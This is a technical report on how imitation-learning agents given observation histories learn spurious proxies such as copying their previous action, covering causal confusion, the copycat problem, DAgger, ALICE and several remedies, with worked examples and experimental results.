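# When Observations Are Not Markovian: How Agents Learn Spurious Proxies from History

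## States, observations and histories

In machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses actions one after another, such as a program that steers a car, a robot arm, or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy is the rule that turns what it receives into its next action. What the agent receives at one moment is often not enough to act on. A single camera frame shows the car in front but not its speed, and a picture of a kitchen does not show which cupboards a robot has already searched. Designers therefore give many agents some record of the past. The record supplies the missing facts, but it also contains much else. Training can make the policy depend on an incidental feature of the record, one that accompanies the right action throughout the training data but stops doing so once the agent acts for itself. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to prevent it.

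### The Markov property

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes in discrete time steps. At step t, the agent receives the state Sₜ of its environment and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time.

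A state, in this sense, is a description of the situation that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting what follows. That requirement is the Markov property, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes as

P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, …) = P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

A signal is Markovian if predicting the next state from the full history always gives the same result as predicting it from the present state and action alone. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process, so the same task can be Markovian under one description and not under another.

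*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms that need memory, provides an example used throughout this report. A robot must add two spoonfuls of sugar to a cup of coffee. The sugar dissolves, so the camera shows the same scene whether the cup contains zero, one or two spoonfuls. Suppose the robot earns a reward for stopping with exactly two spoonfuls in the cup. Stopping then earns the reward in only one of these three situations, although the picture and the action are identical in all of them. The robot can distinguish the situations only by using the past. The picture alone is therefore not Markovian, but the picture together with the number of spoonfuls in the cup is.

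At each step the agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state. A partially observed Markov decision process models this case. In their lecture slides *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto build it from an ordinary Markov decision process by adding a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation for a given action and state. In the coffee task, the hidden state includes the number of spoonfuls, and the observation function returns the same picture whatever that number is.

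An agent whose observations are not Markovian can always recover a state by keeping its full history. At step t, this history is the sequence of observations and actions so far, (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A signal is Markovian if no other information from the past would improve predictions made from it. The full history includes everything the agent has observed and done, so it is always a valid state, as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) points out.

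The history lengthens at every step, so an agent that uses all of it as its state never encounters the same state twice in one run. The number of possible histories grows exponentially. If each attempt at a spoonful can succeed or miss, ten attempts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, but the robot only needs to know whether the cup holds no spoonfuls, one, two or too many. This growth is central to the explanation by Sobol Mark and colleagues, who argue that no practical set of demonstrations can cover the histories a robot may produce. A robot that misses the spoon several times has a history quite unlike the expert's, though the state of the task has not changed. Theorists have exact criteria for treating two situations as the same. One is bisimulation, which groups situations that give the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities.

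### Supplying the past

Memory here means the part or summary of the history that the agent can use when it acts. The simplest kind is a window, where the policy receives the last few frames instead of one. Two consecutive frames are enough to show how fast a car is moving, which a single frame can't. But the policy loses all access to a frame once it is older than the window. If the robot takes longer over the second spoonful than the window lasts, the first spoonful is no longer in the window when the robot must decide whether to stop.

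A recurrent summary avoids that sudden cutoff. The agent keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it at every step using its previous value, the last action and the new observation. Santana gives the hidden state of a recurrent neural network as the usual example. Such a summary could keep a count of spoonfuls throughout the task if the network learns to do so in training.

The remaining option is a stored memory, where the agent saves records and later retrieves them. By default, language-model agents reread their entire transcript of past messages, actions and results before each step. When the transcript grows too long, designers summarize it or store information outside the model. Chittepu and colleagues mention MemGPT, which moves text between a limited working context and an external store, and another system that scores stored memories by recency and relevance. A coffee robot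 with this kind of memory might save a note after each spoonful and check its notes before deciding whether to stop.

Any of these methods can fail to provide a state, because the window may be too short, the summary may lose the count, or the search may miss the note. They also give the policy information that nobody intended it to use. For example, a few frames of video show where the arm has just been, and therefore what the last command was, and a long record shows how much time has passed.

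### Learning from an expert

Many of these agents learn by behavioural cloning, the supervised training of a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. For example, a person might steer the robot arm to make fifty cups of coffee, and a neural network would then learn to predict the person's command from each recorded history. Developers usually hold out some demonstrations from training and measure the prediction error on them.

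A rollout is a run in which the learned policy chooses the actions itself, as when the robot makes a cup of coffee with nobody at the controls. Distribution shift, which many authors call covariate shift, is the difference between the histories seen in training and those the agent meets in its own rollouts. For example, the robot spills a spoonful, which the person never did in training.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy's expected number of errors in a rollout can grow as T²ε in the worst case, where T is the number of steps in the task and ε is the policy's probability of error per step on situations that the expert visits. This happens because one error can lead to situations that the expert never demonstrated, where further errors are more likely. With ε = 0.01 and T =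 100, the policy would average one error per run on held-out demonstrations, but the worst-case bound for its own rollouts is 100, an error at every step.

A less extreme case, which Ross and colleagues take from earlier work by Kääriäinen, shows the mechanism at its barest. A predictor learns to produce the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and errs with probability ε. At test time it must read its own previous output instead. An error now becomes the input to the next prediction and persists until another error happens to cancel it. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is

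T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹]/(4ε) + 1/2,

which for the same ε and T comes to about 29. Nothing about the predictor has changed between the two conditions except the source of its input.

The obvious remedy is on-policy training, in which the learner trains on situations that its own current policy brings about. Reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and reward, often works this way. Sobol Mark and colleagues observe that on-policy reinforcement learning routinely uses memory, whereas adding histories often harms imitation. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the classic on-policy method for imitation. It starts from a policy cloned in the ordinary way. The learner acts, the algorithm records the states it reaches, and the expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds the labelled states to all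 the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not spend the run in situations that a better one would never enter.

In the coffee task, the robot would miss a spoonful and carry on, and the expert would label the resulting history, which no demonstration had contained, "scoop again". With such labels, the guarantee improves to an extra cost of at most uTε for a policy that errs with probability ε on the states it reaches itself. Here u bounds the harm that one wrong action does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the bound in the example above falls from 100 to 1. However, labelling takes the expert's time, and Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*,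 consider repeated querying impractical in many settings, since a person must judge the right control for a moving machine they are not controlling.

### Confounders and interventions

Some accounts of this problem use terms from causal inference. A confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both the expert's actions and what the agent observes. For example, if a recording has no sound, a siren that makes the driver brake and the other cars in view pull over is a confounder. An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside, so its value gives no evidence about its usual causes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver is nearly always braking in recorded frames with the light on, so the probability of braking given the light, P(a | s), is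 high. If an experimenter switches the light on by hand, the driver brakes no more often than before, so the probability of braking given the intervention, P(a | do(s)), is the ordinary rate of braking.

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action "confounders" because they influence the present observation and are also associated with the present action. Spencer and colleagues object that these variables are in the data. By the usual test, s and a are unconfounded exactly when P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), and Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in the experiments at issue after accounting for every recorded variable. They argue that plain cloning would recover the expert if it had unlimited demonstrations that reached every situation. They therefore attribute the error to limited data or a policy class too narrow to contain the expert's policy, and argue that distribution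 shift turns this error into failure.

Hidden variables raise a separate difficulty, which *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies in a simulated recommender system. The expert could see context that the recordings left out. Imitation from 100 expert trajectories reached the optimal score when that context had the same distribution in training and in use, but its score fell as the two distributions diverged.

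### More information, worse behaviour

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that several earlier projects got the best behaviour from policies that saw only a single frame. This is surprising because a policy with access to history can ignore whatever it does not need, so it would be expected to do at least as well as one without it. The policies with longer histories predicted held-out demonstrations better, but they earned less reward in rollouts.

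A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, whose figures de Haan and colleagues reprint, illustrates the pattern. Two networks of identical design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but only one received a record of the car's own past positions. That network had the lower perplexity on validation data (0.834 against 0.989), meaning that it assigned higher probability to the expert's actions. On the road it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, but the standard deviations were 5.72 and 2.55, so these counts are better evidence that it collided more often than of how much more often.

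Most accounts attribute this to a spurious proxy in the extra information, meaning a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but stops doing so when the agent acts or conditions change. Proxies can occur even without a history. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on visual imitation, gives the example of a coffee-making robot that may learn to locate a cup by looking at a bowl, because the two are always side by side in training. A history creates more opportunities for proxies because it contains traces of the agent's past actions. The best-known case is the copycat policy, which recovers the previous action from the history and repeats it.

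The sugar task also has a proxy: the number of scooping movements can stand in for the number of spoonfuls in the cup. An expert who never misses makes two movements per cup, so the two numbers match in every demonstration, and a network that counts movements will predict each recorded decision perfectly. But if the robot misses once in its own rollout, it will stop after two movements with only one spoonful in the cup.

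A robot that lacks information fails differently. If it sees only the current picture, it faces the same scene three times per cup, and the demonstrations pair that scene with "scoop" twice and "stop" once. The best it can do is assign these actions probabilities of two thirds and one third. If it samples its actions from those probabilities and never spills, it stops after exactly two spoonfuls with probability (2/3)² × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 per cent. If it always takes the likelier action, it never stops. This fault is visible in the held-out demonstrations, where a policy that always scoops gets a third of these decisions wrong. Giving the robot a memory addresses the fault, but would not help the movement-counter, which already has one.

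Relying on such a proxy also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of its training recordings and performs poorly on new ones by the same person. Held-out demonstrations can reveal overfitting, but not a proxy that holds in those demonstrations too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons, where each shape tended to appear in its own part of the image. A standard network learned to classify by location, and no test on images generated the same way could distinguish that rule from one based on shape. More images of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, fifty more cups from an expert who never misses would not help the robot, because in each of them two movements still mean two spoonfuls. A recording in which the expert misses and scoops a third time would count against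 the proxy.

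## Imitators that are shown the expert's previous action

The easiest way to study a spurious proxy is to add one deliberately. In 2019, de Haan and colleagues did this by including the expert's previous action in the input of cloned policies. Their paper is now dated. The networks were small, the tasks were simple simulations, and other researchers have since disputed its explanation and proposed other remedies. But researchers still use its test and its example of a brake light.

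In the full example, two networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings, one with the dashboard in view and one with it covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the network trained with the dashboard covered drives well. The other has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on.

Suppose the recorded driver holds the brake for 50 frames, and the brake light in each frame shows the previous frame's command. The light is off only in the first frame, so a network that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in the other 49. On the road, the light shows the network's own previous command. While the light is off, the network does not brake, so the light stays off, whatever is in front of the car. If something does make the network brake, the light comes on and the network never releases the brake. Spencer and colleagues call this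 failure to release the brake "latching" and list several self-driving projects that ran into it.

### The previous action as an extra input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper uses a simulated one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

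Each task had two versions. In the "confounded" version, the policy also received the previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Atari screens had no symbol. Both versions used the same network design and demonstrations.

All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies given the original input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss but also lower reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

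A symbol in the corner of a screen is an artificial cue. For a natural one, de Haan and colleagues turned to the Grand Theft Auto V networks with and without a record of the car's past positions. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained those networks in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* by cloning the game's own navigation system from 2.5 million frames. The networks received views of the road from the driver's seat and from above, with the past positions shown in the overhead view. Wang and colleagues tested each network ten times in each of eight unfamiliar places and let the game take over whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds. The figures given earlier are for an overhead view that turns with the car, but the original paper also has a version with north always at the top.

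| Overhead picture | Past positions | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The pattern is the same in both pairs of rows, so it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Comparisons between rows are safer than any single figure. A true perplexity cannot fall below 1, and Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a negative log likelihood. If it is one, and uses natural logarithms, the network with past positions gave the expert's action a typical probability of about 43 per cent, against 37 per cent without them. The distances have no stated unit. If they are in metres,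 269 metres between interventions would suggest about 0.37 interventions per 100 metres rather than the reported 1.30, so a few long runs may dominate the average.

De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion, meaning that the policy relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. Wang and colleagues explained them more simply, as behavioural cloning overfitting to the expert's data distribution. Neither team checked whether the driving network was repeating its previous action. The question is still open for newer policies. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) found that policies given the 24 preceding states fitted the demonstrations better but could still perform worse. It suggests that the policy may copy its previous action, or that a larger input may leave more room for distribution shift.

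### Searching for the inputs to keep

If an imitator fails because it relies on the wrong inputs, the natural remedy is to hide them, but recordings alone may not reveal which they are. In MountainCar, the two real causes of the expert's action, the car's position and velocity, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it. The previous action shared 0.654 bits, more than position did. A standard method of causal discovery then measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. When De Haan and colleagues tried this, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits. The previous position, velocity and action fully determine the car's current position and velocity, which therefore add no further information, so the method wrongly rules them out as causes.

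De Haan and colleagues therefore let the policies act, or asked the expert new questions. They first trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs. For n inputs, a mask G is a list of n zeros and ones that says which inputs to keep, so there are 2ⁿ masks. The network computes

f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X is the list of inputs and X ⊙ G sets the hidden ones to zero. The network also receives G itself, so that it can tell a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. Training draws masks at random and minimises the error in predicting the expert's action. The result is 2ⁿ policies in one set of weights. MountainCar has three inputs and so eight masks, and the right one keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action.

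The second step searches over the masks, using either rewards or the expert. With rewards, the program draws a mask, runs the corresponding policy for an episode and records the total reward. After each episode it fits a linear regression, whose weights estimate how much keeping each input raises the reward. Inputs with higher weights are then more likely to appear in the next mask. At the end the program returns the most probable mask. The linear form keeps the search manageable because Pong, with 30 inputs, has about a billion masks but needs only 30 weights. However, a linear score cannot represent cases where two inputs are useful only together.

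When an expert is available to query, the program collects situations by running a mixture of all the masked policies. It asks the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most, then favors the masks whose predictions match the answers. In the brake-light example, it would be useful to ask about a frame with a pedestrian in the road and the light off. A policy that relies on the view of the road would brake there and one that relies on the light would not, so a single answer from the driver would distinguish the two.

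The search that used rewards found the right mask in MountainCar and Hopper and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. De Haan and colleagues compared it with dropout, an earlier remedy that hides random inputs during training but not afterwards. Dropout helped in both tasks, but much less. The version that queried the expert earned more reward than DAgger for the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

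The Atari results were more mixed. A game screen has no list of inputs, so de Haan and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, to reduce each frame to 30 or 50 numbers. This compression lowered the reward somewhat. Searching by reward then matched the original policy trained on compressed frames in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confounded policy in Enduro, while dropout helped only in UpNDown. Querying the expert did not help in any of the three games. They suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

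The method also depends on each input representing one feature. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Searching by reward also requires a reward signal, which cloning does not need, and it lets policies with bad masks act. For a car, that would mean letting a policy that ignores pedestrians drive, at least in a simulator.

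In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) start each demonstration from a randomly chosen state instead of relying on rewards or questions to the expert. Genuine inputs at the first step vary with that state, as do the expert's next few actions, but a displayed "previous action" does not, because the expert took no action to reach the starting state. Their program therefore keeps an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically related to both that input and an upcoming action. In a pole-balancing task, this did nearly as well as hiding the previous action by hand. With a simulated two-jointed arm, it did much better than plain cloning but worse than hiding the previous action by hand, probably because the autoencoder had not separated the features cleanly.

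All these masks treat an input as either useful or harmful. In the tests the previous action was useless, so hiding it did no harm. Spencer and colleagues note that real controllers often need their past actions, for instance to move smoothly. The coffee robot also needs its history, because a mask that hid it to stop the robot from counting movements would also hide the evidence that a scoop had missed.

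### Was anything confounded?

Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in these experiments. They attribute the failures mainly to feedback, in which a policy's mistake becomes part of its next input and makes another mistake more likely.

Suppose a 100-step recording shows a driver waiting at a red light for one step, then going for the remaining 99 steps after the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong about this recording only once, when the driver sets off, so its error rate ε is 0.01. In its own run, it never sets off and is wrong 99 times. The policy has all the information it needs, and the recording includes the decisive step, a green light after a stop. A network that fitted that step as well as the others would go. Training can still produce a policy that copies because the decisive step is only one in a hundred.

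In the same example, a green light after a stop makes up 1 per cent of the recorded steps and 99 per cent of the steps in the policy's own run, a ratio of 99. Let C be the largest such ratio over all situations. A policy that errs on a fraction ε of the expert's steps can then err on at most a fraction Cε of its own. If each error adds at most u to the loss, the errors add at most TCuε over T steps. In the example, T = 100, C = 99, u = 1 and ε = 0.01, so this bound is 99, which equals the number of errors. The older bound, T²ε, gives 100.

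Spencer and colleagues use C to divide imitation problems into three regimes. The table gives the bounds for T = 100, u = 1 and ε = 0.01 (ε = 0 in the easy regime).

| Regime | Can the policy class represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations reach every situation? | Bound for cloning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required once ε = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε | 5 if C = 5 |
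| Hard | No | No, so C is infinite | T²ε | 100 |

In the easy regime, the advice is to collect more data and use a flexible enough network. In the hard regime, only repeated access to the expert, as in DAgger, can reduce the bound to uTε, which is 1 here. This improvement also requires mistakes to be reversible. If the bound is on task loss and one wrong action takes ten steps to undo, u and the bound are both 10. If the action can't be undone, DAgger may do no better than cloning.

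In the sugar task, C is infinite if the expert never misses. Recordings with an occasional miss would make it finite.

For the Goldilocks regime, named for its moderate difficulty, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, which needs a simulator and the stored demonstrations but no further input from the expert. One version runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates how much more often it meets each situation than the expert did, and increases the weight of the matching demonstrations by that factor in the next training round. In the traffic-light example, the step at which the driver sets off would get a weight of 99, so the measured error from copying the previous action would no longer be only 1 per cent. The bound is Tu(ε + γ), where γ is the error in estimating the weights. With γ = 0.02, the bound is 3.

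Spencer and colleagues could not show such a gain on the usual benchmarks, because plain cloning already did too well there. With 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 in MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. Adding the previous action raised the MountainCar score only to −105.4. They conclude that earlier reports of failure came from weak optimisation or an unsuitable network.

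This is good evidence about MountainCar, but it covers little of the original study because the comparison does not test adding the previous action in Hopper or any Atari game. In Walker2d, which is similar to Hopper but has two legs, adding the previous action lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, although the results varied widely.

More recent Atari results support de Haan and colleagues' finding that imitators do worse when shown the previous action. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) cloned human players in 15 games, with and without the previous action drawn on the screen. Plain cloning scored lower with the action shown in all 15, though the size of the drop depended heavily on the game. The average score fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert, but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway. These results do not refute Spencer and colleagues' explanation, which predicts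 trouble when data are limited, because there was little more than an hour of play per game on average.

Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right about one case: if a variable that influences the expert is missing from the recordings, cloning can fail even with unlimited data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a test for such cases, which uses a diagram of what influences what to decide whether a policy with given inputs can imitate the expert. Recent authors distinguish this problem from spurious correlations that arise without hidden variables. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) lists de Haan and colleagues' work under the second problem, which agrees with Spencer and colleagues' view.

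### Asking people what mattered

The person giving the demonstration usually knows which features matter, and two methods from 2025 collect that knowledge during the demonstration instead of searching for it afterwards. Banayeeanzade and colleagues record where the expert looks. For each frame, their program turns the gaze points from that moment and the moments around it into a map of the places that held the player's attention. Training then minimises

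L = L_BC + λL_GP,

where L_BC is the usual cloning error, L_GP measures how far the network's own pattern of activity differs from the gaze map, and λ sets the balance between them. The trained policy needs no eye tracker.

With the previous action on the screen, gaze training raised scores by an average of 27.1 per cent over plain cloning, while the best earlier method in the comparison gained 17.9 per cent. But the gaze-trained policy matched what plain cloning had scored without the action shown in only 4 of the 15 games.

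*CIVIL* relies on more deliberate help from people. Before a demonstration, they attach small printed markers to the objects that matter, and they name those objects aloud while guiding the robot. The program uses the marker positions as training targets and blacks out the rest of the picture. A second stage of training teaches the robot to extract the same features from ordinary pictures, so it can then work without markers or speech.

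In a user study, ten people had five minutes per method to teach a robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about nine demonstrations when they used markers and speech, and about eleven when they didn't. The robot trained with the markers and speech succeeded in more than 77 per cent of tests, against about 40 per cent for plain cloning. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the objects, each with three separately trained policies, and eight of the ten people had worked with robots before. If a teacher forgets to mark an object that matters, the program would black it out.

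Both methods guide where the network looks in an image, which is enough when the proxy is a bowl beside the cup or a symbol in the corner, but does not help when the previous action is visible in the movement of the objects the expert is watching. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for policies that recover the previous action from a sequence of frames.

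## Imitators that infer the previous action from past frames

Two consecutive frames can reveal a driver's last command. If nothing in the picture has moved, the car is standing still, and the last command was almost certainly to brake. A copycat policy infers the previous action from such clues and repeats it, a failure that Wen and colleagues called the "copycat problem" in 2020. Hiding an input worked for de Haan and colleagues because they had added the previous action as an input themselves. Here, the frames that reveal the last command also show how fast other road users are moving, so hiding them would remove that information too.

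Their example is again a car at a red light, this time with a longer wait. Suppose the driver brakes for the first 50 of 100 steps, then the light turns green and the driver presses the throttle for the other 50. From the second step on, a policy that repeats the previous action predicts 98 of 99 actions correctly, only one fewer than a policy that responds to the light. But in a rollout, the policy that repeats its previous action keeps braking, so the car never starts.

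Wen and colleagues expect this problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the history. A policy can then infer the previous action and copy it, which is accurate on the recordings. The previous action usually can't be recovered from a single frame, which would explain why policies that see only one frame have sometimes driven better than policies with a history.

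### A test for copying

If a policy copies its previous action, its actions should be easier to predict from past actions than the expert's are. Wen and colleagues tested this by training a small two-layer network to predict each action from the previous nine. They trained it once on the expert's runs and once on the cloned policy's rollouts, then compared the errors on held-out runs.

The experiments used six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Besides Hopper and Walker2d, these were Humanoid (a human-shaped body), Ant (four legs), HalfCheetah (a running robot that moves in a vertical plane) and Reacher (an arm that moves its tip to a target). The experts received the full state, while the cloned policies received only positions, such as joint angles, and needed two consecutive observations to work out velocities. The table gives the mean squared error of the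 predictions and includes a control, a policy cloned from the full state with no history.

| Task | Unit | Expert | Cloned from full state, no history | Cloned from two observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10⁻³ | 8.60 | 2.55 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 10⁻¹ | 6.93 | 6.32 | 0.18 |
| Ant | 10⁻² | 6.91 | 3.56 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | 10⁻² | 2.47 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| HalfCheetah | 10⁻² | 9.81 | 3.32 | 2.97 |
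| Reacher | 10⁻⁵ | 1.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

In every task, the policy with two observations was more predictable than the expert. A reviewer of the paper by Wen and colleagues suggested a cause other than copying. If an expert's actions vary at random in the same situation, a cloned policy learns something close to their average, which is smoother. The control policies help separate the two causes because they could average in this way but had no earlier observation to copy from. Averaging explains very little of the fall in prediction error in Humanoid, most of it in HalfCheetah, and practically all of it in Reacher, so the evidence for copying is much stronger in some tasks than in others.

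The policies that were most predictable compared with their experts tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. In HalfCheetah, the prediction error for the cloned policy's actions was about a third of the expert's, and the policy earned 61 per cent of the expert's reward. In Humanoid, the error was about a thirty-eighth of the expert's, and the policy earned 11 per cent. But the Ant policy earned 75 per cent with an error only a tenth of the expert's, and six tasks of very different difficulty cannot show that copying caused the losses. Individual rollouts are more direct evidence. One Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it needed to bend, and some HalfCheetah robots never moved from their resting position.

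Copying can limit even a policy that benefits from its history. The second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. In Walker2d, the reward rose from 363 to 592, while the expert earned 2,428. A comparison with single-observation policies would therefore have missed the problem. The test depends on the kind of policy, since newer diffusion policies for robot arms show the reverse pattern, with actions less predictable than the expert's.

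### Removing only the surplus

One possible fix is to remove the previous action from the policy's internal features. Wen and colleagues did this by dividing the policy into an encoder E, which turns the history into a list of numbers e, and a decoder F, which turns e into the next action. A third network D, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from e, while training adjusts the encoder to make those predictions worse.

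Carried through fully, this would remove too much. In the traffic-light example the previous and next actions agree 98 times out of 99, so features that carry no information about one can carry almost none about the other. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the next action aₜ as well, and call it a target-conditioned adversary. The encoder and decoder minimise

L(F(e), aₜ) − αL(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁),

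where L measures prediction error and α sets the weight of the second term, while the adversary minimises its own error. In terms of information, the encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ), the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both e and the next action are known.

The 99 predictions in the traffic-light example show what this changes. The previous action is "brake" in 50 of them and "throttle" in 49, so without other information its uncertainty is almost exactly one bit. Once the adversary has the next action, very little uncertainty remains. If the next action is "brake", the previous one was too. If the next action is "throttle", the previous one was "throttle" in 49 cases out of 50. The average uncertainty is now

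(50/99) × [−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98] ≈ 0.07 bits.

Features that record the previous action reduce this figure to zero, so the second term penalises them. Features that record the colour of the light leave it at 0.07, because in this example the colour adds nothing to what the adversary already learns from the next action. These features also predict all 99 actions correctly instead of 98. Both terms now favour the policy that responds to the light, and neither pushes the encoder to discard the information that the two actions share.

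The full method also has an information bottleneck, which adds noise to e and penalises the amount of information e carries. In Hopper, the bottleneck raised the reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. In all six tasks, the full method did better than or about as well as every other method that used only recordings. DAgger with 1,000 expert queries did better in most of the tasks where Wen and colleagues tried that number.

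They also checked the features e in Hopper, using the adversary without the bottleneck. The error in recovering the previous action from e and the next action rose from 0.38 to 5.97 thousandths. The next action alone gave an error of 5.00 thousandths, so e no longer helped recover the previous action. The error in predicting the expert's next action on held-out data also rose, from 0.89 to 9.48 thousandths, yet the reward increased from 293 to 683.

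Some of the improvement came from the bottleneck alone rather than from removing the previous action. The bottleneck alone raised the Hopper reward to 473 and did as well as the full method in HalfCheetah. In Humanoid, which showed the strongest sign of copying, the full method made actions about seven times less predictable but raised the reward only from 565 to 671, compared with the expert's 4,963, so copying was evidently not the main obstacle there. Very low predictability is also not a goal in itself, since the treated policies in Reacher and Walker2d were less predictable than the experts and still earned much less.

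### Remedies for camera images

The adversary worked on short lists of joint positions, but Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement on images. Three later remedies, all tested in the driving simulator CARLA, address the problem in other ways.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) reweight the training examples in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*. They argue that cloning favours copying the previous action whenever a policy that drives well has a larger error on the recordings than a policy that copies. In the traffic-light example, copying is wrong once in 99 predictions. A network that responds to the light but misreads two frames would have a larger error, even though its car would leave the junction. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous.

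One method first trains a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. It then trains the actual policy with more weight on the steps where this network fails, such as the moment the light turns green. If the step at which the driver sets off counted 50 times, copying the previous action would be wrong on 34 per cent of the total weight (50/148) instead of 1 per cent.

In dense traffic, with the car's speed withheld from the policy, this weighting raised successful runs from 25.7 to 36.8 per cent. When the policy also received the speed, the weighting raised success from 33.0 to 43.4 per cent, but a policy with a single frame reached 42.7. The history then added almost nothing, probably because speed was the main information missing from a single frame. The method can also go wrong if a recording contains mistaken actions, because past actions do not predict them and the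 method treats them as important. Very large weights also left some cars unable to stay in their lane.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains one part of the network to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from past frames. A second part chooses the action from the current frame and the first part's features. While the driver waits at the light, the change is zero whatever the previous action was, so learning to predict it is less likely to make the features encode that action. Training the second part doesn't alter these features, which keeps the copying shortcut from returning through them. In dense traffic, the number of successful runs out of 100 rose from 34.1 to 52.0.

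Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying by intervention. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep going, then replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one, which makes the car appear to have been standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of cases, the keyframe-weighted policy in 23.0 per cent, and their own policy in 16.2 per cent. A stationary car with a clear road ahead should start, so a policy that stops there is probably copying. However, the repeated frames also make every other vehicle appear stationary, so some of the stops may be reasonable responses to traffic that seems to be blocking the road. The differences between policies are therefore more informative than the percentages.

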